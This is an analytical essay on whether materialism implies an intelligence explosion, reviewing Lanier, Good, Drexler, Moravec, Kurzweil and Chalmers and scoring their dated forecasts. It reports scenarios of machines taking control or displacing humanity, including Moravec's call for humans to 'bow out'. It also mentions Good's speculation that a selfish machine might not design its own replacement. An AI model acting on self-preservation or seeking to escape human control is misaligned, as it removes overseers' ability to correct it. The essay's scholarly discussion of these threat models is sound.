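# Does materialism lead to belief in an intelligence explosion and the end of the human era?

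## The claim that materialism leads to a machine takeover

Materialism, or physicalism, is the metaphysical view that everything that exists, including minds, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical facts. In an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which design better ones again, and rapidly reach superintelligence. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. In 2000 the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier argued that a popular form of materialism leads to the forecast of an intelligence explosion, and from there to the end of the human era.

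Lanier (2000) wrote *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for the online forum Edge, with three writers chiefly in mind: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. He wrote that their "eschatologies", a theological term for doctrines of how the present order ends and what follows it, follow "directly and, it would seem, inevitably" from an understanding of the world that the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had put most sharply. Lanier admitted that he had no idea what Dawkins and Dennett thought of the forecast, and he could hardly picture them speculating about nanorobots taking over the planet. He therefore asked whether they saw some flaw in the logic leading from their view to that conclusion. Jacques Du Pasquier (2002), who quoted Dennett's curt reply on a mailing list, reports that Dennett told Lanier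 to do "some real criticism" and dismissed the hope of early physical immortality through cell repair as a technocratic fantasy.

### The six beliefs

Lanier called the outlook he was attacking "cybernetic totalism". He had no quarrel with cybernetics itself, Norbert Wiener's study of feedback and control. What he disliked was the habit of treating one great metaphor as the only one. His "partial roster" of the component beliefs has six entries:

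1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or does not matter because it is a side effect.
4. Darwin's account of biology, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power for a given price every year and a half or so, will speed up the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
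6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, life and matter will become as changeable as software, and computers will very soon overwhelm all the other patterns, people among them. Lanier gave the date as "maybe in about the year 2020". To be human afterwards would be impossible, or else something nobody can now imagine.

The sixth belief is that the human era will end, and Lanier says a person must hold the other five before accepting it. Every scenario of this kind starts with computers clever enough to design their own successors. Somebody has to write the software for the first of them, and Lanier saw no evidence that humans could. Believers therefore expect software to evolve by itself, which Lanier sees as using Darwin as a *deus ex machina*. They expect this to happen quickly because of Moore's law. Beliefs 2 and 3 allow them to reject the objection that a person has something,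 such as experience, that no machine could have.

Little of this is materialism. Belief 2 comes closest, since materialists deny that a person has a soul in addition to a body. But saying that a person is no more than a pattern is a stronger claim than denying the soul. A materialist can equally well think that a person is a particular living animal or a pattern that could continue in other hardware. Belief 1 is a preference about explanation. A physicist who puts fields and particles first, and treats information as one useful way of describing them, can reject it without accepting anything nonphysical.

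Belief 3 covers two different beliefs, that experience does not exist or that it is a side effect with no influence on anything. Some materialists hold the first, but others say that experience is real and is a process in the brain. The second has usually appealed to dualists, who hold that mind and matter are distinct. Kurzweil rejects both, and in *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, he lists this as a point on which they agree. So one of the three visionaries arrived at the sixth belief without the third, which means that the first five are not all prerequisites for it, contrary to what Lanier had supposed.

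Beliefs 4 and 5 go well beyond materialism. Lanier shows how a materialist might reject belief 4. He notes that evolution produced feet, claws and fins but never the wheel, which people invented, and he wonders whether the brain, when it reasons, does something that began in a Darwinian process but that no Darwinian account can explain. He insists that he is not a creationist and that nature needed no extra ingredient to produce people. Belief 5 is about engineering, and a materialist has no more reason than a believer in souls to expect faster processors to lead to better programs. Lanier thought that software was, if anything, getting worse, and he saw the most likely flaw in the whole line of reasoning here, in confusing the ideal computers of theory with real ones. If he was right about that, the forecast fails for a reason unrelated to the nature of minds.

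### Dawkins and Dennett on life and mind

Dawkins supplied the argument about heredity. *The Telephone Exchange of Life* (Dawkins, 1994) argued that Francis Crick and James Watson's discovery in 1953 of what genes are had killed off vitalism, the belief that living matter holds some special force or mystery. Genes turned out to be long strings in a four-letter code, as digital as a compact disc. Dawkins thought the code had to be digital because genes are copied so many times. A tape recording copied from tape to tape ends up as hiss after a hundred generations. A digital receiver rounds each incoming signal to the nearest permitted level and so recovers the message exactly, which is how genes can go through ten million generations without degrading. Natural selection could not work over geological time with less accurate copying. Dawkins concluded that life is "just bytes and bytes and bytes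 of digital information", a line that also appears in his book *River Out of Eden*, as a review in The Independent, *All in a geological blink*, shows.

That view concerns genes, which Dawkins contrasted with nerves in the same essay. A nerve impulse either occurs or does not, which is digital. But the strength of a message depends on the rate of the impulses, which is an analogue quantity, so he considered the nervous system digital only in a weak sense. A reader could therefore accept his account of DNA and still doubt that the brain runs anything like a program.

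Dennett makes a more general claim in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), that algorithmic processes have generated all life on Earth. He says algorithms have three features. First, they are substrate-neutral. Long division works as well in neon lights as in pencil because its power comes from its logical structure, provided the material lets someone follow the steps exactly. Second, their basic steps are mindless, each simple enough for "a dutiful idiot" to perform. Third, they always produce their result if nobody makes a mistake. Dennett thinks natural selection has these features and can therefore produce design without a designer.

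Lanier recalls debates in which Dennett said that people are simply specialised computers. The critic Harvey Blume, writing about Lanier's essay in The American Prospect, similarly quotes Dennett as saying that the best reason for believing that robots might some day be conscious is that humans are conscious, and humans are "a sort of robot" too. Dennett says only that robots might become conscious and doesn't predict that they will.

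Blume goes further on the totalists' behalf, suggesting that if evolution is an algorithm, then a big-brained animal like *Homo sapiens* was close to inevitable and artificial intelligence must come next. Dennett argues against this in his book, using the example of a coin-tossing tournament. If 1,024 people toss in pairs and the winners advance, then after ten rounds somebody will have won ten tosses in a row. The organisers can be certain of getting such a person, but they have no reason to expect any particular person to win, and ten lucky calls don't help predict the eleventh. People who think that natural selection had to produce humans are making the same mistake as a winner who thinks they were bound to win. Dennett writes that evolution can be an algorithm and can have produced us "without its being true that evolution is an algorithm for producing us".

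Selection guarantees only a tendency, much as a tennis tournament favours good players without ensuring that the best one wins. The strength of the tendency towards intelligence is open to dispute. Still, if the process was not bound to produce humans, it is hard to see how it could be bound to produce something post-human. The sense of destiny that Lanier finds among the totalists does not come from Dennett's algorithm.

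### Materialism, functionalism and computationalism

Materialists often also accept functionalism and computationalism, and the argument from materialism to thinking machines usually relies on these two views. Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of its causes and effects, regardless of what it is made of. Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitable program could think.

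A materialist can reject functionalism. Suppose that pain is a certain activity of nerve cells, in the way that water is H₂O. This view involves nothing nonphysical, but it implies that a silicon device that played the same role in a robot would not be pain, just as a clear, drinkable liquid with some other chemistry would not be water. The philosopher John Searle has similar doubts about machines. Chalmers (2010) summarises him in *The Singularity* as holding that even if engineers could emulate a human brain, simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the emulation would not necessarily have a mind.

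Computationalism does not follow from materialism either. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can capture. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain follows rules for handling symbols, but allowed that it might be another sort of mechanism. Chalmers replies to both that an intelligence explosion does not require the machines to be computers. If the brain exploits quantum processes, engineers might build artificial systems that exploit them too. This is a good defence of the forecast, but it does not rely on computationalism, which a materialist can also reject. Functionalism does not entail computationalism either, since a functionalist could side with Penrose by holding that no program can fill some mental roles.

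People also do not need to be materialists to expect thinking machines. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the important inner aspects of a mind.

A forecaster does not need to settle all of this dispute. For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers proposes measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. By that measure, Searle's doubt is not an obstacle to a takeover, though Penrose's would still be one if the physics proved too hard to engineer.

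### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that machines would overtake people is as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should expect them to take control, a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) includes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The classic statement of the mechanism came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, goes as follows:

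1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", as better machines designed better ones in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
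5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Writers now often call this explosion the singularity, though Kurzweil uses that word more widely, for the climax of accelerating technical change.

Three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had described how engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For a little more money, they would get "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought this sequence could stall. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for instance by growing. Machine intelligence might also have a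 ceiling, which would leave people with machines for translation, information retrieval and uninspired poetry, but Good thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed.

None of the five steps is about matter, souls or consciousness. Good leaned towards a mechanical view of thought, and much of the 1965 paper is a theory of neural assemblies with which he hoped to take "more of the magic out of the brain". But he needed that view at most for the assumption that somebody can build an ultraintelligent machine. A dualist who accepted that assumption would have the same reasons as anyone else to accept or resist the remaining steps, which are about design ability. Step 4 is the obvious one to resist, since a machine's ability to design a somewhat better machine does not guarantee an endless run of improvements.

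The argument also leaves the fate of humanity open. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually cut off the end of step 5, the proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good began the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of such a machine. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He still accepted his earlier logic about machine design but had changed his mind about what people would be able to do with the result.

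### What "leads to" could mean

Lanier's word "inevitably" suggests entailment, which means that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Materialism alone does not entail a machine takeover. If a nuclear war in 1962 had permanently ended industrial civilisation, human minds would still have been physical, but no machine would have taken over. A defender can add the premises that somebody will build a thinking machine, that gains in design ability compound, and that nobody intervenes. The conclusion may then follow, but the added premises need their own evidence, because evidence for materialism does not establish them.

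Support is a weaker relation, in which premises make a conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. Materialism supports the prediction that machines will end the human era if that outcome is more probable given materialism than given its denial. Lanier's claim is more plausible in this weaker sense. Chalmers concedes that if nonphysical processes shape human behaviour, and nobody can emulate or recreate them, then human-level artificial intelligence may be impossible. Someone who becomes convinced that no such processes exist therefore has one less reason to doubt the forecast. But the outcome could still be improbable. If, to use invented figures, materialism raised the chance of a takeover from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, a takeover would be ten times as likely, but a materialist should still consider it very unlikely.

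Much of Lanier's essay is about a shared outlook that makes people receptive to the forecast, rather than about either relation. He says that the beliefs are pleasing to the mind, that they get "a free ride" on powerful technologies whose makers hold them, and that technologists have been more vocal about the coming upheaval than natural scientists. Blume adds that Darwinism gives these thinkers a bridge from nature to technology and a feeling of mounting historical tension. Someone used to describing genes, brains and software in one vocabulary may well find it easy to imagine software replacing the other two. Testing this would require looking at who believes the forecast and how they came to believe it. The answer would not settle whether the forecast is correct, because people can be receptive to true predictions as well as false ones.

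### Possible, coming, and coming soon

Materialism bears most directly on what is physically possible. If the human brain is a physical system that thinks, then physical systems that think can exist. But a pyramid twice the height of the Great Pyramid is also physically possible, and nobody expects one to be built. Something possible comes about only if somebody wants it, pays for it and isn't stopped.

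Chalmers includes this condition in his version of Good's argument. He concludes that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) describes the outcome as "likely, but not quite inevitable", which is weaker than Lanier's wording.

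Materialists have no special insight into the timing of an intelligence explosion, which depends on hardware, money and how hard the research turns out to be. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries for human-level artificial intelligence, and "soon after" to mean within decades for each later stage. Good was bolder. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth). The sixth belief on Lanier's list put the turning point at about 2020. All three dates passed without an intelligence explosion. This counts against the forecasts that gave those dates, but it does not show that such machines are impossible, or even that they are far off now.

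Lanier's inference, then, is a chain of four claims:

1. The human mind is material.
2. People will build machines that think, or at least act, as intelligently as humans do.
3. Those machines will set off an intelligence explosion.
4. The explosion will end the human era, through extinction, through a permanent loss of control, or through a change so deep that "human" no longer describes whoever comes after.

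Materialism bears mainly on the step from the first claim to the second. The next step depends on how research and design respond to greater intelligence, and the last depends on what superintelligent machines would do and whether anyone could restrain them. Since each step presupposes the one before, the probabilities multiply. A materialist who gives each of the three steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together a chance of about 51 percent. If the chance of each step is 50 percent, the combined chance falls to 12.5 percent.

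## What Moravec, Drexler and Kurzweil predicted

Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil all expected machines to outthink people, but they gave different reasons and disagreed about what would happen to humans afterwards.

### Drexler's assemblers

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is a popular book about the molecular assembler, a machine that nobody had built. An assembler would be smaller than a living cell and would follow a program to hold reactive molecules in position and bond them together one at a time. Chemists usually stir molecules together and wait for them to collide in the right way. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that an assembler would instead push them into place, so physical force could supply the energy for reactions that would not happen by themselves. They also quote Drexler's caveat that assemblers could not build everything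 that could exist.

Drexler argued from biology that assemblers were possible. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions. If evolution could produce ribosomes without foresight, he thought, engineers should eventually do at least as well. This argument assumes that life runs on ordinary chemistry. Someone who believed in souls could accept that, so the argument depends little on materialism about the mind.

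Drexler separated "technical AI", which would solve engineering problems, from "social AI", which would converse and pass for human, and he cared mostly about the technical kind. He saw an early sign of it in EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had won a war-game tournament with an unorthodox fleet. His forecast also included a claim about the mind. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second and electronic signals about a million times faster, so he guessed that a brainlike electronic device would also think about a million times faster. At that speed, a year of engineering would take about half a minute. Assemblers would help people build these computers, and the computers would help design better assemblers.

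Drexler answered readers who felt that no machine could think by saying that scientists had found no special thinking substance in the brain. He called belief in such a substance "mental materialism", nearly the reverse of what materialism usually means. Like Chalmers, he did not need to settle whether a machine could have experiences, because his argument depended only on how well it could design things.

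An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion assemblers after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had enough raw material. Bacteria can double nearly as fast, but hunger and competitors hold them back. Drexler feared that artificial replicators might be too tough for these limits to stop them. Freitas and Merkle quote his warning in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the gray goo problem. The replicators need not be gray or gooey, but Drexler liked the name because it suggested that something able to wipe out all life might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass.

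Gray goo would end the human era without any superintelligence, because a replicator needs no more intelligence than a germ. Drexler's other great fear was that states might discard their people. States have always needed people to work and fight for them, but a state with replicators and thinking machines could do without them.

Much of the book is about how to avoid these outcomes. Drexler suggested limited assemblers that could make only certain products or could not copy themselves. Researchers could work with more capable ones inside sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone tried to open them. Later, "active shields" would patrol the environment for dangerous replicators, much as an immune system protects the body. He also wanted cooperating democracies to develop the technology first. He did not commit to a year for the first assembler, because he thought it much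 easier to work out what natural law allows than to predict when somebody will do it. If people managed the transition well, he expected great wealth, settlements in space and machines that could prevent ageing by repairing cells.

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced. Drexler now accepted that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). A factory could hold its molecular tools in fixed positions, like the machines on a production line, and people would supply its materials and power. It could still make the parts for a second factory, so production could grow exponentially, but none of its machines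 could function in the wild. Runaway replicators were still physically possible, but manufacturers would have no reason to build them.

Drexler still thought nanotechnology was dangerous. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'* he called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" from more serious concerns. He complained that one newspaper had quoted him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, reported his warning about powerful weapons that do not replicate. He could change his view of grey goo without revising any belief about matter or mind, because that danger, the most famous in his book, had depended on a choice about factory design.

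### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and, a decade later, *Robot*. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) traces both books to a childhood construction set, which gave him the notion that "inanimate parts could be assembled into animate beings". As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, he disagreed with the laboratory's founder, John McCarthy, who thought existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec was working on robot vision, and his computer took hours to match the views from two cameras, while human vision did far more every tenth of a second. He concluded that computers were about a million times too slow.

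He later based a more careful estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows, measuring computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. It updates them about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
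2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain should therefore take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

The third step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, started from the same figure for the retina but multiplied it by only 10,000. The brain has 100,000 times the volume of the retina but only about 1,000 times as many neurons, because retinal neurons are small, and he chose a number in between. That gave 10 trillion instructions per second. By 1998 he was using volume alone. In a later version, quoted in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, he compared weights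 and got a ratio of 75,000. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

Counting neurons instead of using volume would give one trillion instructions per second, a hundredth as much, but this has a fairly small effect on the date because a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings. If computing power for a given price doubles every two years, as it had for much of the century, an error of that size moves the date by about 13 years. If it doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, the date moves by less than seven. A forecast that assumes steady exponential growth is therefore not very sensitive to mistakes about the target, but it depends heavily on whether the growth continues.

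Moravec offered one check on his figure for the brain, based on the 1997 match in which IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the match consistent with his figure. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If he had found an efficiency of one thousandth plausible instead, the same match would have implied a brain of 3 billion MIPS.

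The estimate also relies on a functionalist view of the mind, in which neural tissue matters for what it does. If 100 million MIPS do the work of 100 billion neurons, each neuron gets 1,000 instructions per second, and Moravec admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real one. He counted on very efficient programs that would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, without copying how they do it. A materialist who thought that a mind depends on the chemistry inside each neuron would need a much larger number, or would say that no amount of computing is enough.

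Moravec thought the evidence for a mind lay in a machine's performance, "not its makeup". Even a brain does not look intelligent under a microscope. He expected the engineers who built advanced robots to be the last to credit them with minds, because they would know the mechanism too well.

### Robots as heirs

Moravec did not think that enough computing power would produce a mind by itself. He expected robots to repeat the evolution of animals, and customers to pay for each stage. A robot that cleaned floors would earn the money to develop one that could also dust and tidy, and so on through four generations of "universal robots", machines that could take on almost any physical job. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, gave dates for all four, and in 2000 he raised his figures for the computing power they would need:

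| Generation | Animal | New ability | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (2000) | Dates (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reptile | Handles simple chores as programmed | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2000–2010 |
| Second | Mouse | Learns from success and failure | 30,000 | 100,000 | 2010–2020 |
| Third | Monkey | Rehearses actions in a mental simulation | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 2020–2030 |
| Fourth | Human | Reasons and generalises | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 2030–2040 |

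Moravec's estimate of the computer power needed for fourth-generation robots grew more than thirtyfold in seven years, but he still expected them by about 2040. He explained in the preface to *Robot* that faster growth in computer power had partly offset the greater difficulty.

Moravec thought human-level robots could design their own successors, as in Good's argument, and that this would begin a new stage of evolution in which culture no longer needed human bodies to carry it. In *Mind Children*, he predicted that a "tide of cultural change" would sweep humanity away and that its artificial offspring would replace it. He also borrowed Dawkins's image of natural selection as a blind watchmaker, writing that the watchmaker had made people, but that they had gained partial sight and could now guide its hand. This supports Lanier's suspicion that Dawkins's picture of life had influenced these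 visions. But Moravec was recommending a goal, which doesn't follow from an account of how natural selection works.

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec wrote that robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly, and that this alarmed him less than it alarmed many others because he thought of the machines as humanity's children. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". But parents do not usually think that having able children is a reason to disappear, and a materialist who agreed with Moravec about brains and computers could still want to keep humans in charge.

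Even in Moravec's account, the human era does not end at once. *The Age of Robots* has a long section on retirement, in which automated companies do nearly all the work by about 2050. Robots cannot vote, and human voters tax the companies to pay everybody a pension. The companies' software includes something like a body of corporate law and makes them want to obey it, and law-abiding companies suppress any that go wrong. People may improve their own bodies within limits. Anyone who wants to become a robot must give up their legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with enough money to start a homestead in space.

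These protections would not apply beyond Earth. Former humans and former companies, which Moravec called "Exes", would redesign themselves as they pleased, and neighbours might consume any that fell behind. He thought people who stayed too long on Earth before leaving might also routinely be consumed. By the end of *After Life*, a single civilisation is spreading out from the Sun and "converting nonlife into mind". This ending depends much more on competition than on the nature of minds, because it assumes that the fastest-growing entities will take the most resources and that nobody will be able to stop them.

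### Kurzweil's two dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil set out his forecast most fully in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). All three books rely on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that biological and technological evolution both use the products of one stage to create the next, so each stage comes faster than the last. His main evidence is the price of computation, which fell in the twentieth century across five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He expected a new kind of hardware to take over whenever an old one reached its limits.

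In 1999 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection. The result was 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this level by about 2020 and to match a thousand brains by 2029. He thought the software would come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods. He also predicted that by 2029 machines would claim to be conscious and most people would believe them.

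*The Singularity Is Near* kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI and added 2045 for the singularity. Kurzweil now estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so 10 billion people perform about 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If people then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains. He chose 2045 because he considered this change large enough to call the singularity.

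Kurzweil got 2045 by extending a price curve until it crossed a threshold he had chosen. With computing power doubling every year, a threshold of a million times human brainpower would have made the date ten years earlier. The calculation does not use the feedback at the centre of Good's argument, although Kurzweil believed in that too. He also treated intelligence as an amount of computation. A materialist can disagree, since a billion pocket calculators perform a great many calculations without being intelligent.

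Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines. In the 2030s, tiny robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and link its neurons to computers outside. The artificial part of a person's thinking would then keep growing while the biological part stayed the same, until nearly all of it was artificial. He thought the result would still be human, because he considered going beyond one's limits the most human trait and believed that a person is a pattern that can survive a change of material. He wrote that intelligence would eventually spread into space and reorganise ordinary matter to compute, and that how fast this happened would depend on whether anything could get around the speed of light. In 2024 he repeated both dates and predicted that the merger would make human intelligence millions of times greater by 2045.

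### Three different endings

Lanier used the word "cataclysm" for the event these writers predicted. The word fits Drexler's gray goo, but Drexler described the goo to prevent it, and his book also describes a future in which people live long and prosperous lives. Moravec comes closest to what Lanier feared, since Moravec expected humans to be displaced and was content with that. Kurzweil would have rejected the word "cataclysm". Critics who do not share his view of personal identity may think that the merger with machines he predicted would still end humanity, by gradually replacing each person.

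All three men thought that brains are physical and that engineers could match what brains do, but their predictions of what would follow rested on other assumptions. Drexler thought the outcome depended on who built the technology first and how well they had prepared. Moravec thought competition would decide the outcome, and he approved of the likely winners. Kurzweil's prediction relied on a fast connection between brains and computers. If materialism led to one of these outcomes in the way Lanier suggested, it would be surprising that three of its most enthusiastic followers disagreed so much about which one.

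### The dated forecasts

By late 2026, forty years after Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, nobody had built a general-purpose assembler. Physicists at IBM showed in 1989 that people could position single atoms, by spelling out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, but a machine that builds complicated products atom by atom is much harder to make. Drexler gave no date for the assembler, so he has not missed a deadline. He did better with a less famous forecast in the same book, that linked electronic documents would change how people publish and criticise ideas. The World Wide Web appeared a few years later. He has since turned to AI, and expects it to develop as a range of services more than as a single powerful agent.

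Moravec was frank about his earlier forecasts. In 1978 he thought a crash programme might produce a humanlike machine in ten years. In 1988 he forecast human-level performance in $10,000 computers in forty years, and in 1998 he forecast it in $1,000 computers, again in forty years. He also admitted that the mobile household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not appeared. "But, this time for sure!" he wrote, and predicted small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005 and universal robots by 2010. iRobot launched its Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, although early models did not map the room. No universal robot was on sale in 2010, or in 2020, by which time he had expected a trainable second generation. In 2000 he also expected 100 billion bits of memory, or about 12 gigabytes, to be standard in computers within five years, but most new personal computers in 2005 had a gigabyte or less.

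His main forecast about hardware has done much better. He predicted that 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, would reach home computers before 2030. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that performs about 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second. It cost $1,999, or close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars. An arithmetic operation on a graphics chip is not quite equivalent to an instruction on the computers Moravec had in mind, because the chip reaches its full speed only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once. Even so, the forecast was remarkably good for a 27-year extrapolation. It confirms his curve for the price of computing, but it does not show that his figure for the brain was right.

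Abilities have also arrived in roughly the order Moravec expected. He compared improving computers to a flood slowly covering a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By late 2026, AI systems were proving new mathematical theorems and writing complex software, while robots still struggled with housework. Moravec had predicted that the conventional AI industry would have "superb intellectual capabilities" for sale by about 2030, when robots would be ready to use them. He was wrong to group social interaction with the last skills to be reached, since AI systems could converse fluently well before robots could use their hands skillfully.

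Kurzweil made many more predictions with dates, so his record is easier to score. He graded his own forecasts for 2009 and found 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) divided the 2019 chapter of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 105 statements and had volunteers grade them. They rated more than half false and only about a quarter true or weakly true. For example, Kurzweil had expected nearly all roads to have automated driving systems by 2019. His hardware forecast for 2020 also failed by his own measure. That year, the equivalent of $1,000 in 1999 bought a graphics card capable of about 36 trillion operations per second, less than 1/500 of his figure for the brain.

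Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 looks much stronger than these results suggest. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by then, meaning that judges questioning it by text could not reliably tell it from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people chat with a human and a program at the same time for five minutes and then say which was the human. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a character. The bet requires a harder test, with two-hour interviews, and a program can imitate a person without being able to do everything a person can. But when Kurzweil first gave the date, many AI researchers thought it was wrong by decades or centuries, and by late 2026 few of them could dismiss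 it.

Kurzweil's predicted merger of humans and AI looks less likely. The brain implants that surgeons were testing in the mid-2020s had at most a few thousand electrodes, while the human brain has nearly 100 billion neurons. His plan for the 2030s needs robots small enough to travel through the blood, which would require the kind of nanotechnology that Drexler described and nobody has yet developed. If the AI arrives on time and these robots do not, people will face machines more capable than themselves with no way of merging with them, which would be closer to the future Moravec described than to Kurzweil's.

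## Whether a material mind means that machines can think

The step from a material mind to thinking machines relies most on materialism of all the steps in Lanier's chain. David Chalmers turned it into an argument with explicit premises, so a materialist who doubts the conclusion can look for a premise to reject.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers reasons as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
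2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence (AI) of at least human level.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be such an AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine in this sense, and biologists have found no sign that the brain is an exception. He supports premise 2 by claiming that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating all of a machine's microphysics is one way to emulate it. Premise 3 is close to a definition, because an emulation approximately reproduces patterns of human behaviour, and Chalmers counts anything that does this as an AI.

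Materialism supports premise 1, but the premise requires only that nothing nonphysical changes what the brain does. A dualist who thinks that experience is a by-product of the brain, with no effects of its own, can also accept it. Followers of René Descartes have more reason to doubt it, because he thought that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes predicted that no machine would ever use words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. Chalmers sees little evidence that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. He adds that even if consciousness does influence behaviour, engineers might be able to emulate its influence.

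Premise 2 depends on much more than metaphysics. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, far too many for any computer to track, so a practical emulation would have to leave out nearly all the physical detail. Someone would have to find out which details matter, and a writer in The New Atlantis listed this among the questions that scientists must answer before anyone can emulate a brain. The chemistry inside each neuron, which Moravec expected to leave out, may be one of the details that matter.

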